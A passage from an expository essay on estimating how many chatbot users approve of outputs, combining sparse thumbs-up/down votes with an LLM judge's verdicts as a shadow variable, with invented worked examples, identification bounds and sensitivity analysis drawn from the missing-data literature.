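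*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a comparable assumption. It uses a language model to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments are similar. The study measured the model's error rates on pairs that involved AI reviews, then applied them to pairs in which humans wrote both comments. It calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

It matters a great deal which quantity the operator carries over from voters. A more obvious method would be to see how often voters approved of outputs with each verdict, then assume the same for silent users. Zhao and colleagues' estimate at Amazon, which used quality scores to predict silent users' votes, relied on this step. In the example, it goes badly wrong:

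| Method | Estimated approval |
|---|---|
| Share of votes that are thumbs-up | 43% |
| Share of all outputs labelled good | 72.5% |
| Voters' approval rate for each verdict, applied to silent users | 53% |
| Judge's error rates among voters, applied to silent users | 85% |

Voters approved of 67% of the outputs the judge labelled good, while silent users approved of 94%. A good label was much more likely to be wrong for a voter's output because 57% of voters were displeased, compared with 15% of silent users. The judge's error rates don't depend on the share of displeased users, because they are calculated separately for pleased and displeased users.

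### Why a biased judge can still help

The judge in the example is biased, since it labels 72.5% of outputs good when users approve of 85%. This does no harm, because we can use the votes to measure how often it makes each kind of mistake and correct for them. A much more lenient judge might call 95% of approved outputs and 75% of disapproved outputs good, which is 92% of all outputs, and the correction would still give 85%.

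But leniency makes the corrected estimate less precise. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, which magnifies any error in the share labelled good. A 1-point error in that share becomes a 2-point error in approval when the difference is 50 points, and a 5-point error when it is 20 points, as with the lenient judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the difference is small. The size of the difference matters because a real operator has only a few thousand votes. With unlimited data, any difference would be enough.

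Even a judge that tends to rate bad answers above good ones can narrow the range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* assumes that the judge's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate, but the algebra requires only that the two rates differ. If the judge labelled 30% of approved outputs and 80% of disapproved outputs as good, the reversal would show up in the votes and the equations would correct for it.

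Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data*, express the correction in a form that also helps with more complicated cases, by assigning points to each verdict. In the example, each silent user gets 1.4 points if the judge labelled their output good and −0.6 if it labelled the output bad. These values make the judge's errors cancel, because pleased users average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 point and displeased users average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. Adding up the points of all silent users gives 846,600, the number who are pleased.

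### Shadow variables

Statisticians and economists developed this approach for surveys. A common remedy for missing answers was to find an *instrument*, something that affects whether people respond but not what they think. For example, an operator could make the feedback button more prominent for a random half of users. In *A New Instrumental Method for Dealing with Endogenous Selection*, d'Haultfoeuille (2008) proposed the reverse, a variable that is related to the answer but, among people with the same answer, unrelated to whether they respond. One of the paper's examples is a survey that asks whether people have recently taken drugs. Drug users may be less willing to respond than non-users. Local drug prices affect how many people take drugs but probably don't directly affect whether they respond to the survey.

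Others had already used the same assumption. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, credit the result for binary variables to Ma, Geng and Hu (2003), in *Identification of graphical models for nonignorable nonresponse of binary outcomes*. They explain that with two opinions and two verdicts, there are five unknowns: three for how often each opinion occurs with each verdict, and one vote probability for each opinion. The data also supply five numbers: three for how often each combination occurs among voters, one for the verdicts among silent users, and the vote rate. d'Haultfoeuille extended the result to outcomes of any kind, including continuous ones.

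Miao and colleagues call such a variable a *shadow variable*. Their example is a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, in which many teachers' assessments were missing but researchers had a parent's report for every child. The parent's report is probably related to the teacher's assessment, but among children whom teachers would assess the same way, it is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds. Like the parent's report, an AI judge's verdict is a second, less reliable source of information about the missing answer, which here is whether the user approved of the output.

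An operator can ask a language model to judge any output, whereas shadow variables such as drug prices and parents' reports are available only by luck. But a generic model's verdicts may not distinguish between users' opinions well enough to give a single value for approval. Chen and colleagues therefore call a variable a *weak shadow variable* if it satisfies the exclusion restriction but may not contain enough information to determine approval exactly.

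### Three opinions give a range

Suppose a different assistant has thumbs-up, neutral and thumbs-down buttons. Of its 1,000,000 outputs, 500,000 please their users, 350,000 leave them indifferent and 150,000 displease them. Pleased users vote with probability 0.6%, indifferent users with probability 0.2% and displeased users with probability 3%. The judge still gives only two verdicts. It labels as good 80% of the outputs that please users, 60% of those that leave them indifferent and 30% of those that displease them. These numbers are also invented.

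| Verdict | Thumbs-up | Neutral | Thumbs-down | Silent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2,400 | 420 | 1,350 | 650,830 |
| Bad | 600 | 280 | 3,150 | 340,970 |

There are now three unknowns, one for each opinion, but still only two equations. The judge labelled 65.6% of silent users' outputs good, and different mixtures of opinions can produce that figure. If no silent user were displeased, it would take 28% pleased users and 72% indifferent ones. If no silent user were indifferent, it would take 71% pleased and 29% displeased. These two mixtures are the ends of the range:

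| Opinion | Lowest approval | Truth | Highest approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 281,750 | 500,000 | 709,580 |
| Indifferent | 713,750 | 350,000 | 700 |
| Displeased | 4,500 | 150,000 | 289,720 |

With the judge's verdicts, approval is between 28.2% and 71.0%, and disapproval is between 0.45% and 29.0%. Without them, the ranges would be 0.3% to 99.5% and 0.45% to 99.6%. The verdicts narrow the range by 57% for approval and 71% for disapproval. They don't raise the minimum for disapproval, because pleased and indifferent users alone could account for every verdict on silent users' outputs.

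The populations at the two ends of the range are implausible, because every displeased user votes at the lower end and every indifferent user votes at the upper end. The operator can rule out such cases by adding assumptions about who votes, many of which are also linear in w. If indifferent users are no more likely to vote than pleased ones, approval is at most 62.3%. If displeased users are at most ten times as likely to vote as pleased ones, approval is at least 35.5%. Both assumptions are true in this example, where displeased users are five times as likely to vote as pleased ones.

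### When the verdicts determine the answer

Whether there is a single answer or a range depends on a condition called *completeness*. When opinions have a fixed number of grades, the voters' counts form a table with a row for each verdict and a column for each opinion. Completeness means that this table has *full column rank*, so no column is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. At most one set of values w(y) can then satisfy the equations.

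Completeness requires at least as many possible verdicts as possible opinions. A two-way verdict can't satisfy it for three opinions, and Chen and colleagues note that a yes-or-no label for whether a task was completed can't satisfy it for a five-point rating. *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026) faces the same problem with Chinese household debt, where the outcome is continuous but the shadow variable records only whether a household had urban or rural registration. According to the paper, a single answer is still possible if the analyst assumes a particular formula for how missingness depends on the outcome. Chen and colleagues assume no such formula and accept a range instead.

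Having enough verdicts doesn't guarantee completeness. Suppose a judge chooses between good, mixed and bad, with these probabilities:

| Opinion | Good | Mixed | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Indifferent | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Displeased | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The probabilities for indifferent users are exactly halfway between those for the other two groups. The judge therefore gives two indifferent users' outputs the same verdicts, on average, as the outputs of one pleased and one displeased user. No amount of data from this judge could distinguish a product that leaves everyone indifferent from one that pleases half its users and displeases the rest. If the judge instead labelled indifferent users' outputs good 30% of the time, mixed 50% and bad 20%, completeness would hold and the equations would have a single solution.

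Unlike the exclusion restriction, completeness can be checked directly by the operator. Chen and colleagues show that if the exclusion restriction holds and every opinion and verdict occurs among voters, the table for voters has the same rank as the one for all users. But a table can have full rank and still be close to failing completeness. For customer-service dialogues rated from 1 to 5, they report that a language model's predictions gave a *condition number* of around 1,000. This number measures how much small relative errors in the inputs can grow in the solution, and its best possible value is 1. Solving the equations exactly would therefore be unreliable, even though they have a unique solution.

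*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) distinguishes a judge that is only slightly relevant from one that fails completeness. If completeness fails, the range remains no matter how much data the operator collects. If the judge satisfies completeness but is only slightly relevant, the data determine a single answer, but the operator may need an enormous number of votes to find it.

### Some averages are exact even when approval isn't

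Li and colleagues show which quantities an incomplete judge can still determine exactly. The points from the two-opinion example illustrate their result. In the three-button example, giving 1.4 points for a good verdict and −0.6 for a bad one again produces an average of 1 for pleased users and 0 for displeased ones. Indifferent users average 0.6 × 1.4 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.6. The operator therefore knows the average of a satisfaction score that gives pleased users 1, indifferent users 0.6 and displeased users 0. That average is 0.71 for every population that fits the data.

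Few operators would choose that score, but it is close to the familiar mean rating on a scale where displeased is 1, indifferent is 2 and pleased is 3. With the judge's verdicts, the mean must be between 2.28 and 2.42, and its true value is 2.35. Without them, it could be anything from 1.01 to 2.99. The same votes and verdicts leave approval uncertain by 43 percentage points. The mean is much easier to determine because mistaking two indifferent users for one pleased and one displeased user changes approval but not the mean.

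The mean rating would be known exactly if the probability of a favourable verdict rose by the same amount with each grade. A simulation by Chen and colleagues comes close to this. Users rate a product from 1 to 6, and a judge gives a favourable or unfavourable verdict. The probability of a favourable verdict is 5% for users who would give a 1 and rises by 15 points per grade, to 65% for those who would give a 5. It rises by only 5 points, to 70%, for those who would give a 6. The interval for the mean rating is 3.89 to 4.13, and the true mean is 3.90. The entire width comes from the smaller last step, because a favourable verdict is almost as likely for a 5 as for a 6. The true mean is near the lower end because 90% of users who would give a 6 respond, so few of the silent users are in that group.

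Chen and colleagues also prove a minimum for how much a judge narrows the range of a mean rating. With a two-way verdict, the upper end falls by at least the silent share times the difference between how often the judge labels outputs good for silent users and how often it does so for voters who gave the top rating. In the three-button example, that is 0.99 × (0.80 − 0.656), or 0.14. The actual fall was 0.57, so the guarantee can be quite loose. Still, the judge always narrows the range if those two rates differ.

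### Asking the judge another question

An operator who needs approval itself can add equations by asking the judge something else. In the three-button example, suppose the judge also decides whether each answer fully solved the user's problem. It says yes for 70% of pleased users, 20% of indifferent users and 10% of displeased users. Among silent users it would say yes 432,310 times, which gives a third equation:

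2,100 × w(pleased) + 140 × w(indifferent) + 450 × w(displeased) = 432,310

The numbers on the left are the votes of each kind on outputs that the judge marked yes. This equation and the two earlier ones have a single solution, in which approval is exactly 50% and disapproval exactly 15%. The new question works because it separates pleased users sharply from indifferent ones, which the original verdict did not. A question with yes rates of 70%, 50% and 20% would add no information by itself, because those rates are the original ones minus 10 percentage points.

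Combining the answers to two questions can provide more information than looking at each separately. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers, and the operator can treat each combination as a verdict with its own equation. Suppose a second judge answers the original question with the same error rates as the first, but makes its mistakes independently. Its verdicts alone would add nothing, but the two judges would both label the output good for 64% of pleased users, 36% of indifferent users and 9% of displeased users, and those rates supply the missing equation. The operator doesn't have to assume independence, because voters' outputs show how often each combination occurs for each opinion. The second judge would add no information if it always agreed with the first.

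An operator who asked five yes-or-no questions would have to divide only 700 neutral votes among 32 combinations of answers, an average of about 22 each. Solving for approval from the two similar judges is also more sensitive to error than using the question about solved problems. An error in the share of silent users' outputs that both judges label good becomes ten times as large in estimated approval, while an error in the share of answers that solved the problem becomes about 2.3 times as large.

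An extra question that satisfies the exclusion restriction can't widen the identification interval, since it only adds constraints. But each added question might violate the restriction. If the operator uses combinations of answers, the restriction must hold for the combinations, not just for each question separately. A question that violates the restriction can exclude the true approval rate from the interval, and this error may make the interval look more informative.

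## What happens to users who have no strong opinion?

In the three-button example, indifferent users had a neutral button and voted on 0.2% of outputs. Most chat assistants have only thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so a user who finds an answer neither good nor bad has little reason to vote and no button that fits. If these users never vote, the linear program that combines votes with verdicts can give a precise but badly wrong answer.

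### Zero votes count as zero users

Chen and colleagues require users with every grade of opinion to have some chance of voting, so π(y) must be above 0. *Discrete Choice Models for Nonmonotone Nonignorable Missing Data* (2016) needs a similar assumption to recover a full population from incomplete records.

The linear program needs some users with each opinion to vote, because it accounts for silent users by multiplying the number of voters with each opinion by w(y). If an opinion has no voters, the result is zero users, whatever w(y) is. The opinion then drops out of every equation, and the program counts its silent users under the remaining opinions.

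The requirement is that every opinion produces some votes, not that every user votes. Many users never vote on anything. This is not a problem as long as other users with the same opinion do vote and the judge's verdicts follow the same pattern for voters and non-voters. But if the operator solves a separate program for each group of users, every opinion must produce votes within every group, which becomes less likely as the groups get smaller.

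Suppose we remove the neutral button from the three-button population. Of 1,000,000 outputs, 500,000 still please their users, 350,000 leave them indifferent and 150,000 displease them. The judge's labels and the votes of pleased and displeased users stay the same, but indifferent users no longer vote.

| Verdict | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Silent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2,400 | 1,350 | 651,250 |
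| Bad | 600 | 3,150 | 341,250 |

An operator who assumes that every user is either pleased or displeased will solve two equations for two unknowns and conclude that 71% approve and 29% disapprove. The true figures are 50% and 15%, with the other 35% indifferent. The judge labels 60% of indifferent users' outputs good, the same share as it would for a group of 60% pleased and 40% displeased users. The calculation therefore counts 210,000 of the 350,000 indifferent users as pleased and the other 140,000 as displeased.

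The result looks plausible. Both unknowns are positive, and the implied κ of 3.7 is believable, although the true value is 5. Another million outputs would roughly double every count in the table but leave the estimate at 71%.

### What the verdicts can still rule out

An operator who suspects that some users never vote can turn the equations into inequalities. Pleased and displeased users can't account for more of the silent users' good verdicts than there are, but they can account for fewer, because the rest may belong to people who never vote. The same is true of the bad verdicts:

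2,400 × w(1) + 1,350 × w(0) ≤ 651,250

600 × w(1) + 3,150 × w(0) ≤ 341,250

Approval is highest if every silent user whose output the judge labelled good is pleased. There are then 271 silent pleased users per thumbs-up, and about 817,000 pleased users in all. Disapproval is highest if every silent user whose output the judge labelled bad is displeased, which gives 492,000 displeased users. Both unknowns are at their lowest value, zero, if every silent user is indifferent.

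| Rate | Truth | Votes alone | Votes and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 50% | 0.3% to 99.55% | 0.3% to 81.7% |
| Disapproval | 15% | 0.45% to 99.7% | 0.45% to 49.2% |

The judge can still set an upper limit on each rate, but it can no longer raise the lower limit. When indifferent users had a button and sometimes clicked it, the lower limit on approval was 28.2% with the same judge.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, give a short proof that explains why the minimum collapses. They study classifiers applied to data that include a class absent from the labelled data. Users who never vote are such a class. The proof shows that one can move the same fraction of every known class into the new one, and adjust the new class's features to match, without changing the unlabelled data.

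If half of the silent pleased and displeased users in the example are actually indifferent, there are 671,250 indifferent users instead of 350,000, and the judge labels 64% of their outputs good instead of 60%. Every count in the table of votes and verdicts stays the same, but approval is now 25%. If all of those silent users are indifferent, approval drops to 0.3%. These populations would produce the same data at any sample size, so collecting more votes cannot distinguish them. Indifferent users can also be reclassified as silent pleased or displeased users, but only until the indifferent group has no good or no bad verdicts left, and this limit produces the caps.

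Asking the judge more questions helps less here than it did when indifferent users voted. In that case, asking whether each answer fully solved the problem reduced the range for approval to a single value. Here, the same question lowers the maximum from 81.7% to 62.1% but does not change the minimum.

### Assumptions about people who never vote

Raising the minimum requires an assumption about indifferent users. A fairly mild one is that the judge labels their outputs good at least as often as displeased users' outputs and no more often than pleased users', so between 30% and 80% of the time. This assumption alone lowers the maximum to 71% for approval and 29% for disapproval. These are the same figures that the two-opinion formula wrongly gives as the actual rates, but here they are correct upper limits. If the operator also has reason to think that at most 35% of users are indifferent,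 approval must be at least 36%.

In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) show what an exact answer requires. Their motivating example is a diagnostic system trained to recognise known diseases when a new one, such as COVID-19, arrives. They assume that each known disease keeps the same symptoms, which corresponds to the exclusion restriction. An exact answer then requires a set of observations that never occur with the new disease and that are enough on their own to tell the known diseases apart.

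A judge with only two verdicts can't meet this condition, because it needs both to separate pleased from displeased users and must still give one of them to indifferent users' outputs. A judge that can also answer "no clear reaction" might do better. Suppose it answers "pleased" for 40% of pleased users and never for anyone else. If it gives that verdict for 198,800 silent users, dividing by 0.4 gives 497,000 silent pleased users, which is the correct number.

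I would be wary of relying on this in practice, though.

An indifferent user may type "thanks" out of habit. Indifferent users don't vote, so the operator can't use votes to measure how often the judge mistakes this for pleasure. Liu and colleagues also consider such conditions hard to enforce, and instead assume a formula for how the distribution of features differs between classes. That formula would rule out almost nothing if the judge gave a two-way verdict, and with a more detailed score the operator would have to trust the formula for people whose opinions nobody has recorded.

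### Do people with mild opinions really stay silent?

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service about how often they rated songs they loved, hated or felt neutral about. 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for neutral ones. But only 2% said they never rated neutral songs, fewer than the 7% who said they never rated songs they hated.

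So users can record mild opinions less often than strong ones and still record some of them. The radio service made mild opinions easier to record than a chatbot does, since it had a five-point scale and used the ratings to choose what to play. The analysis also included only people who had rated at least ten of the songs in the study, and it relied on what they said about their own habits. It therefore doesn't show that an indifferent chatbot user ever votes. Chen and colleagues' simulation is even further from thumbs votes, because even the opinions least likely to be rated have a 20% chance of producing a rating.

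### Two buttons for four opinions

People with mild opinions can also cause trouble when they do vote, because they share a button with people who feel strongly. Suppose users have four grades of opinion, again with invented numbers:

| Opinion | Outputs | Chance of a vote | Votes | Labelled good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 up | 90% |
| Content | 650,000 | 0.1% | 650 up | 75% |
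| Annoyed | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 down | 45% |
| Furious | 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 down | 15% |

Delighted and content users both approve, so true approval is 85%. Users in every grade sometimes vote, and within each grade, whether they approve is unrelated to whether they vote. The exclusion restriction holds for the four grades.

The judge is more accurate for users who vote thumbs-up or thumbs-down than for those who don't vote, so its accuracy among voters can't be assumed to hold for everyone. Delighted users are 24% of those who approve but cast 75% of the thumbs-up. Since the judge recognises delight more easily than contentment, it labels 86% of thumbs-up outputs good, compared with 79% of all the outputs that users approve of. Furious users likewise cast most of the thumbs-down, so the judge labels only 20% of those outputs good, compared with 35% of all the outputs that displease users.

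The operator sees only thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and applies the voters' rates to silent users. The judge labelled 72.1% of silent users' outputs good, and the equations give an approval rate of 78.4%. The interval has zero width and misses the true approval rate by nearly 7 points.

The estimate can be too low or too high. Overstating how often the judge recognises approval lowers it, and understating how often the judge mislabels disapproval raises it. If content users voted as readily as delighted ones, only the second mistake would remain, and the estimate would be 89%.

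With four separate buttons, there would be four unknowns and two equations, so the interval for approval would be wider but correct, from 60.2% to 94.9%. At the lower end, all silent users are delighted or annoyed, and at the upper end they are all content or furious. The two-button interval has zero width only because it treats users within each pair as interchangeable. Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* announced a partial version of this change, adding a button for titles that viewers love beside the existing one for titles they like. Such a button would also let an operator measure how the judge treats each grade of approval.

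A real product may have both problems, with some users never voting and the rest sharing buttons. The inequalities are then no longer guaranteed to hold, because they also assume that the voters' verdicts are typical of each button. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions that earlier work on new classes relied on for an exact answer are also insufficient when the known classes change.

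### Does an indifferent user approve?

In the three-opinion example so far, only pleased users count as approving. An operator could reasonably count users with no strong opinion as well. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia, reads "Canberra" and closes the window may feel nothing in particular about the answer, even though it did everything they wanted.

The choice of how to count indifferent users changes both the true approval rate and what we can infer about it from the data. In the table, we use the population without a neutral button and assume nothing about how the judge treats people who never vote. For the forced choice, we assume that half of the indifferent users would pick thumbs-up.

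| Meaning of approval | True rate | Range from votes and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The user is pleased | 50% | 0.3% to 81.7% |
| The user is not displeased | 85% | 50.8% to 99.55% |
| The user would pick thumbs-up if forced to choose | 67.5% | 0.3% to 99.55% |
| The user is pleased, among users with an opinion | 76.9% | 0.6% to 99.5% |

If approval means the absence of displeasure, the judge provides a useful minimum, because an upper bound on the share of users who disapprove gives a lower bound on the share who don't. If approval means choosing thumbs-up when forced to vote, the judge's verdicts don't tighten the worst-case bounds, because indifferent users might all pick the same thumb and we can't learn which one from people who vote. The 81.7% upper bound is therefore valid only if people who never vote don't count as approving.

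Survey researchers have long disagreed about what a middle answer means. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked each of 3,113 people in Britain in 2008 one of three questions, on subjects such as genetically modified food, then asked those who answered "neither/nor" what they had meant. The vast majority had no opinion and had chosen the middle answer to save face. The researchers had picked subjects on which they expected many people to have no view. A chatbot user has at least read the chatbot's answer, but may not know whether it is any good, for instance before trying a recipe or filing a tax form.

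Other people may have an opinion but not have made the effort to work it out. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) raise this possibility in *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality*, about surveys that let respondents decline to give a view. Moderate answers can also contain subtle or contradictory ideas, as Kowalski and Perrin (2024) discuss in *I have to pick a percentage now*. A user who likes an output's content but dislikes its tone might be an example.

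Pressing these people to pick a side doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden preference. Sturgis and colleagues describe an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues (2009), who asked respondents in the middle which way they leaned. Counting the leaners as mild supporters or opponents made the measure less valid, and Malhotra and colleagues concluded that people who had placed themselves in the middle belonged there. This is a reason not to define approval by a forced choice. An operator can instead report separate rates for pleased and displeased users, which leaves indifferent users out of both.

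## Is the judge's verdict unrelated to the decision to vote?

With four grades of opinion and two buttons, the estimate was wrong because the judge's accuracy among voters differed from its accuracy among silent users. The same can happen when every user is either pleased or displeased. A judge that always got the opinion right would satisfy the exclusion restriction, because its verdict would never vary among users with the same opinion. The restriction therefore requires the judge's mistakes to be as common among voters as among silent users with the same opinion.

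In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Chen and colleagues relied on the fact that users never see the judge's verdict. The verdict therefore can't directly affect the vote, but the two could still have a common cause, most obviously the conversation, which the user and the judge both read. Anything in the text that makes the judge err and also changes how readily people vote will violate the restriction.

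Length could do this. In the following invented example, half of all outputs appear in long conversations and half in short ones:

| Conversation | Users who approve | Chance of a vote | Approved outputs labelled good | Disapproved outputs labelled good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 60% | 2% | 70% | 20% |
| Short | 90% | 0.5% | 90% | 40% |

True approval is 75%, but an operator who pooled all the conversations would estimate 85.3%. Four fifths of the votes come from long conversations, where the judge is harsher, so it labels good only 75% of the outputs that voters approve of, compared with 82% of all approved outputs. An operator who recorded length and solved the equations separately for long and short conversations would get 60% and 90%, which average to the correct 75%.

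A refusal could also affect both the verdict and the vote. Suppose the judge labels every refusal bad, and users whose requests are refused click thumbs-down more readily than users who are displeased for other reasons. The judge would then look better at spotting displeasure than it is, and the estimate of approval would be too high.

Tone can have the opposite effect. Suppose 170,000 of the 850,000 pleased users in the million-output example type a word of thanks. They vote on 1.2% of their outputs, and the judge labels all of their outputs good. The other 680,000 vote on 0.2% of theirs, and the judge labels 75% of those users' outputs good. Overall, pleased users still vote on 0.4% of their outputs, and the judge still labels 80% of their outputs good. But thankful users cast 60% of the thumbs-up votes, so the judge labels 90% of thumbs-up outputs good, and the estimate drops from 85%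 to 70.8%. The equations still give positive values for both unknowns, so the operator has no warning that the estimate is wrong.

Earlier shadow variables often came from a source further removed from the missing answer than a judge's verdict is. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) suggests using the original price of a home in surveys where some owners don't report its current value. That price was set before the survey, whereas a judge's verdict comes from the same conversation that the user is deciding whether to rate.

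Satellite data offer a closer comparison. In *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024), Rambachan, Singh and Viviano study experiments in which researchers have satellite readings but not the outcome itself. They use a separate sample to learn how readings relate to outcomes, then assume that the same outcome produces the same pattern of readings in the experiment. They find this most plausible when both samples use the same satellite and have similar seasons, soil and land use. Running one judge with one prompt on every output is like using the same satellite for both samples. But conversations may differ in topic, length and tone between voters and silent users, as season or soil may differ between samples.

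### Choosing what to ask the judge

The revised paper by Chen and colleagues makes a more careful argument by separating the parts of a transcript that shape the user's opinion from those that shape the decision to vote. The restriction holds if the judge's verdict depends on the parts that shape opinion and not on those that shape voting, so that the verdict and the vote are related only through the user's opinion. Whether it holds therefore depends largely on what the operator asks the judge.

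They recommend asking the judge about things like whether the assistant resolved the problem, which should affect voting mainly by pleasing or displeasing the user. They also recommend leaving interaction histories, demographics, habits and detailed personas out of the prompt, because these may help a judge predict opinions but also help it predict who votes. An operator who has these details should treat them as recorded characteristics, like length in the example above.

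Questions for the judge should be impersonal and factual. One of their prompts asks the judge to play the customer and answer "How would you rate this interaction?" Another asks, from a service auditor's point of view, "Was the issue resolved or clearly moved to a workable next step?" After experiments with simulated voters, they consider auditor-style questions about resolution the strongest candidates.

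This advice would solve the problem with thankful users if their thanks didn't affect the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge assesses only whether the answer did what the user asked, and its verdict is yes for 75% of pleased users, thankful or not, and for 15% of displeased ones. The equations then give 85% again. The operator could keep thanks from affecting the verdict by hiding the user's later messages from the judge. But a message such as "that still doesn't work" may be the best evidence of the user's opinion in the transcript, so hiding it could make the judge much less relevant.

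Even a factual question, such as whether the assistant refused, can violate the restriction, because a refusal may make users more likely to vote than an equally displeasing answer would. A neutral question also doesn't solve the problem in the four-grade example, where annoyed and furious users press the same button.

### A comparison with missing at random

The main alternative is to assume that opinions are missing at random given the transcript, meaning that among users with the same transcript, pleased and displeased users are equally likely to vote. Zhao and colleagues used a version of this assumption for their second estimate at Amazon, with six quality scores instead of the full transcript.

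Neither assumption implies the other. Suppose two developers make the same request and receive the same code, but it fails on one developer's machine. If that developer is more likely to vote, opinions are not missing at random given the transcript. Exclusion can still hold, because it allows voting to depend on opinion. In the example of long and short conversations, voting depends only on length, which is visible in the transcript, so opinions are missing at random, but exclusion fails until the operator accounts for length.

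Adding detail also affects the two assumptions differently. A richer description of the conversation generally makes missing at random more believable, because it helps the operator account for everything that might affect voting. But a more detailed verdict may make exclusion less believable, since each added detail might directly affect voting.

For thumbs votes, I find exclusion more believable than missing at random if the operator chooses the question well. Missing at random requires the transcript to contain nearly everything about a user's opinion that affects whether they vote, and people often leave without typing whether the answer worked. Exclusion allows the decision to vote to depend on what only the user knows.

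### When a lender chooses whose outcome to observe

Bücker describes a setting in which no useful variable satisfied exclusion. A German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. It learned whether those 4,000 borrowers repaid (169 defaulted), but not whether the rejected applicants would have. Acceptance corresponds to a vote, and repayment to the user's opinion.

A 2013 analysis of these data, which Bücker co-wrote, needed a characteristic that predicted repayment but had no separate connection with acceptance. It used the number of months at the current address because this was the least significant predictor of acceptance. Bücker has now reproduced that analysis and checked whether the variable predicts repayment, which the original did not do. The variable scored 0.33 on a scale where an irrelevant variable scores about 1 on average and the conventional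 standard is 10.

None of the other characteristics the bank recorded would have worked either. Four of the 13 passed a test of exclusion, but none of those four scored above 3.0 for relevance. Only the credit bureau score met the standard for relevance, at 16.8, and it had the third-strongest connection with acceptance. Bücker found the same pattern in 1.8 million applications made in 2014 to Lending Club, an American lender. All six characteristics failed the test of exclusion, and the credit score affected acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

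Bücker proves that this follows from how lenders choose. Suppose a lender combines the recorded characteristics into the score that best predicts repayment, and a higher score always means a better chance of acceptance. Any characteristic that changes the score then changes the chance of acceptance, even among applicants with the same repayment outcome and otherwise identical records, so exclusion fails. The best score leaves out only characteristics that would not improve its predictions, so exclusion can hold only for those. Exclusion can still hold for a characteristic that predicts repayment if the lender's formula can't represent the relationship. For example, a formula that adds up straight-line effects would not capture a risk that is high for both very low and very high values.

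The proof doesn't apply to ordinary votes, because users know their own opinions. A lender must predict repayment from the records and accept or reject applicants based on that prediction. In the proof, repayment affects acceptance only through those records, so outcomes are missing at random for an analyst who has all the records. A user, however, can vote because the answer failed, whatever the transcript shows, and the judge's mistakes may then be unrelated to the vote.

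The parallel is much closer when the operator chooses which users to ask. Suppose an assistant displays a large "Was this helpful?" box only when an automatic score suggests that the conversation went badly. Users who saw the box would vote more, and a judge that picks up the same signs would give them more unfavourable verdicts, even among users with the same opinion. The operator can correct for this by recording who saw the box and analysing the two groups separately.

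The bank's choice of variable also illustrates a poor way to select a judge's question, which is to try several and keep the one whose answers are least related to voting. This favours questions that reveal little about opinion. A valid verdict is normally related to voting across all users, because it reflects opinion and opinion affects voting. In the original million-output example, where exclusion holds exactly, users vote on 1.39% of outputs labelled bad and only 0.56% of those labelled good. Bücker likewise found that more relevant variables appeared to violate exclusion more, even in simulations that satisfied it by construction.

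### Allowing for a limited violation

Instead of assuming that exclusion holds exactly, an operator can assume that it is not too far wrong. Chen and colleagues measure the departure by the odds of not voting, which are the number of silent users per voter. Let w(y) be these odds for all users with opinion y, as before, and let u(f,y) be the odds for those among them whose outputs received verdict f. Exclusion makes the two equal. The relaxed program lets them differ by a factor of up to e^ρ, where ρ is the *sensitivity radius*:

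Σ_y α(f,y) × u(f,y) = β(f) for every verdict f

Σ_f α(f,y) × u(f,y) = w(y) × Σ_f α(f,y) for every opinion y

e^(−ρ) × w(y) ≤ u(f,y) ≤ e^ρ × w(y), with every w(y) at least 0

The first line accounts for all the silent users with each verdict. The second makes w(y) the average of the odds for the different verdicts, and the third limits how far the odds for each verdict can be from that average. Once the operator has chosen ρ, every line is linear in the unknowns, so a computer can find the highest and lowest approval rates as easily as before. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting range is sharp. Setting ρ = 0 gives the original program.

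Because votes are rare, the odds of not voting are almost exactly one divided by the vote probability. A radius of 0.288 allows the odds to be off by up to a third, since e^0.288 is about 4/3. Pleased users whose outputs the judge labelled good could then be anywhere from three quarters to four thirds as likely to vote as pleased users in general. The table gives the results for the original two-opinion example, in which the judge labels 80% of approved and 30% of disapproved outputs good:

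| Radius ρ | Largest factor between the odds | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 80.8% to 89.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 76.4% to 93.9% |
| 0.288 | 1.33 | 72.4% to 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 60.3% to 99.55% |
| 0.94 or more | 2.56 or more | 0.34% to 99.55% |

At the bottom of the range for ρ = 0.288, the judge labels as good 85% of the outputs that pleased silent users and 40% of the outputs that displeased them. At the top, those rates are 73.3% and 22.5%. Modest differences between voters and silent users can therefore change the estimate a lot, and more votes would not narrow this range.

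A more relevant judge gives some protection. With a judge that labelled 60% of approved outputs and 40% of disapproved outputs as good, a radius of only 0.1 would widen the range to between 65.4% and 99.55%.

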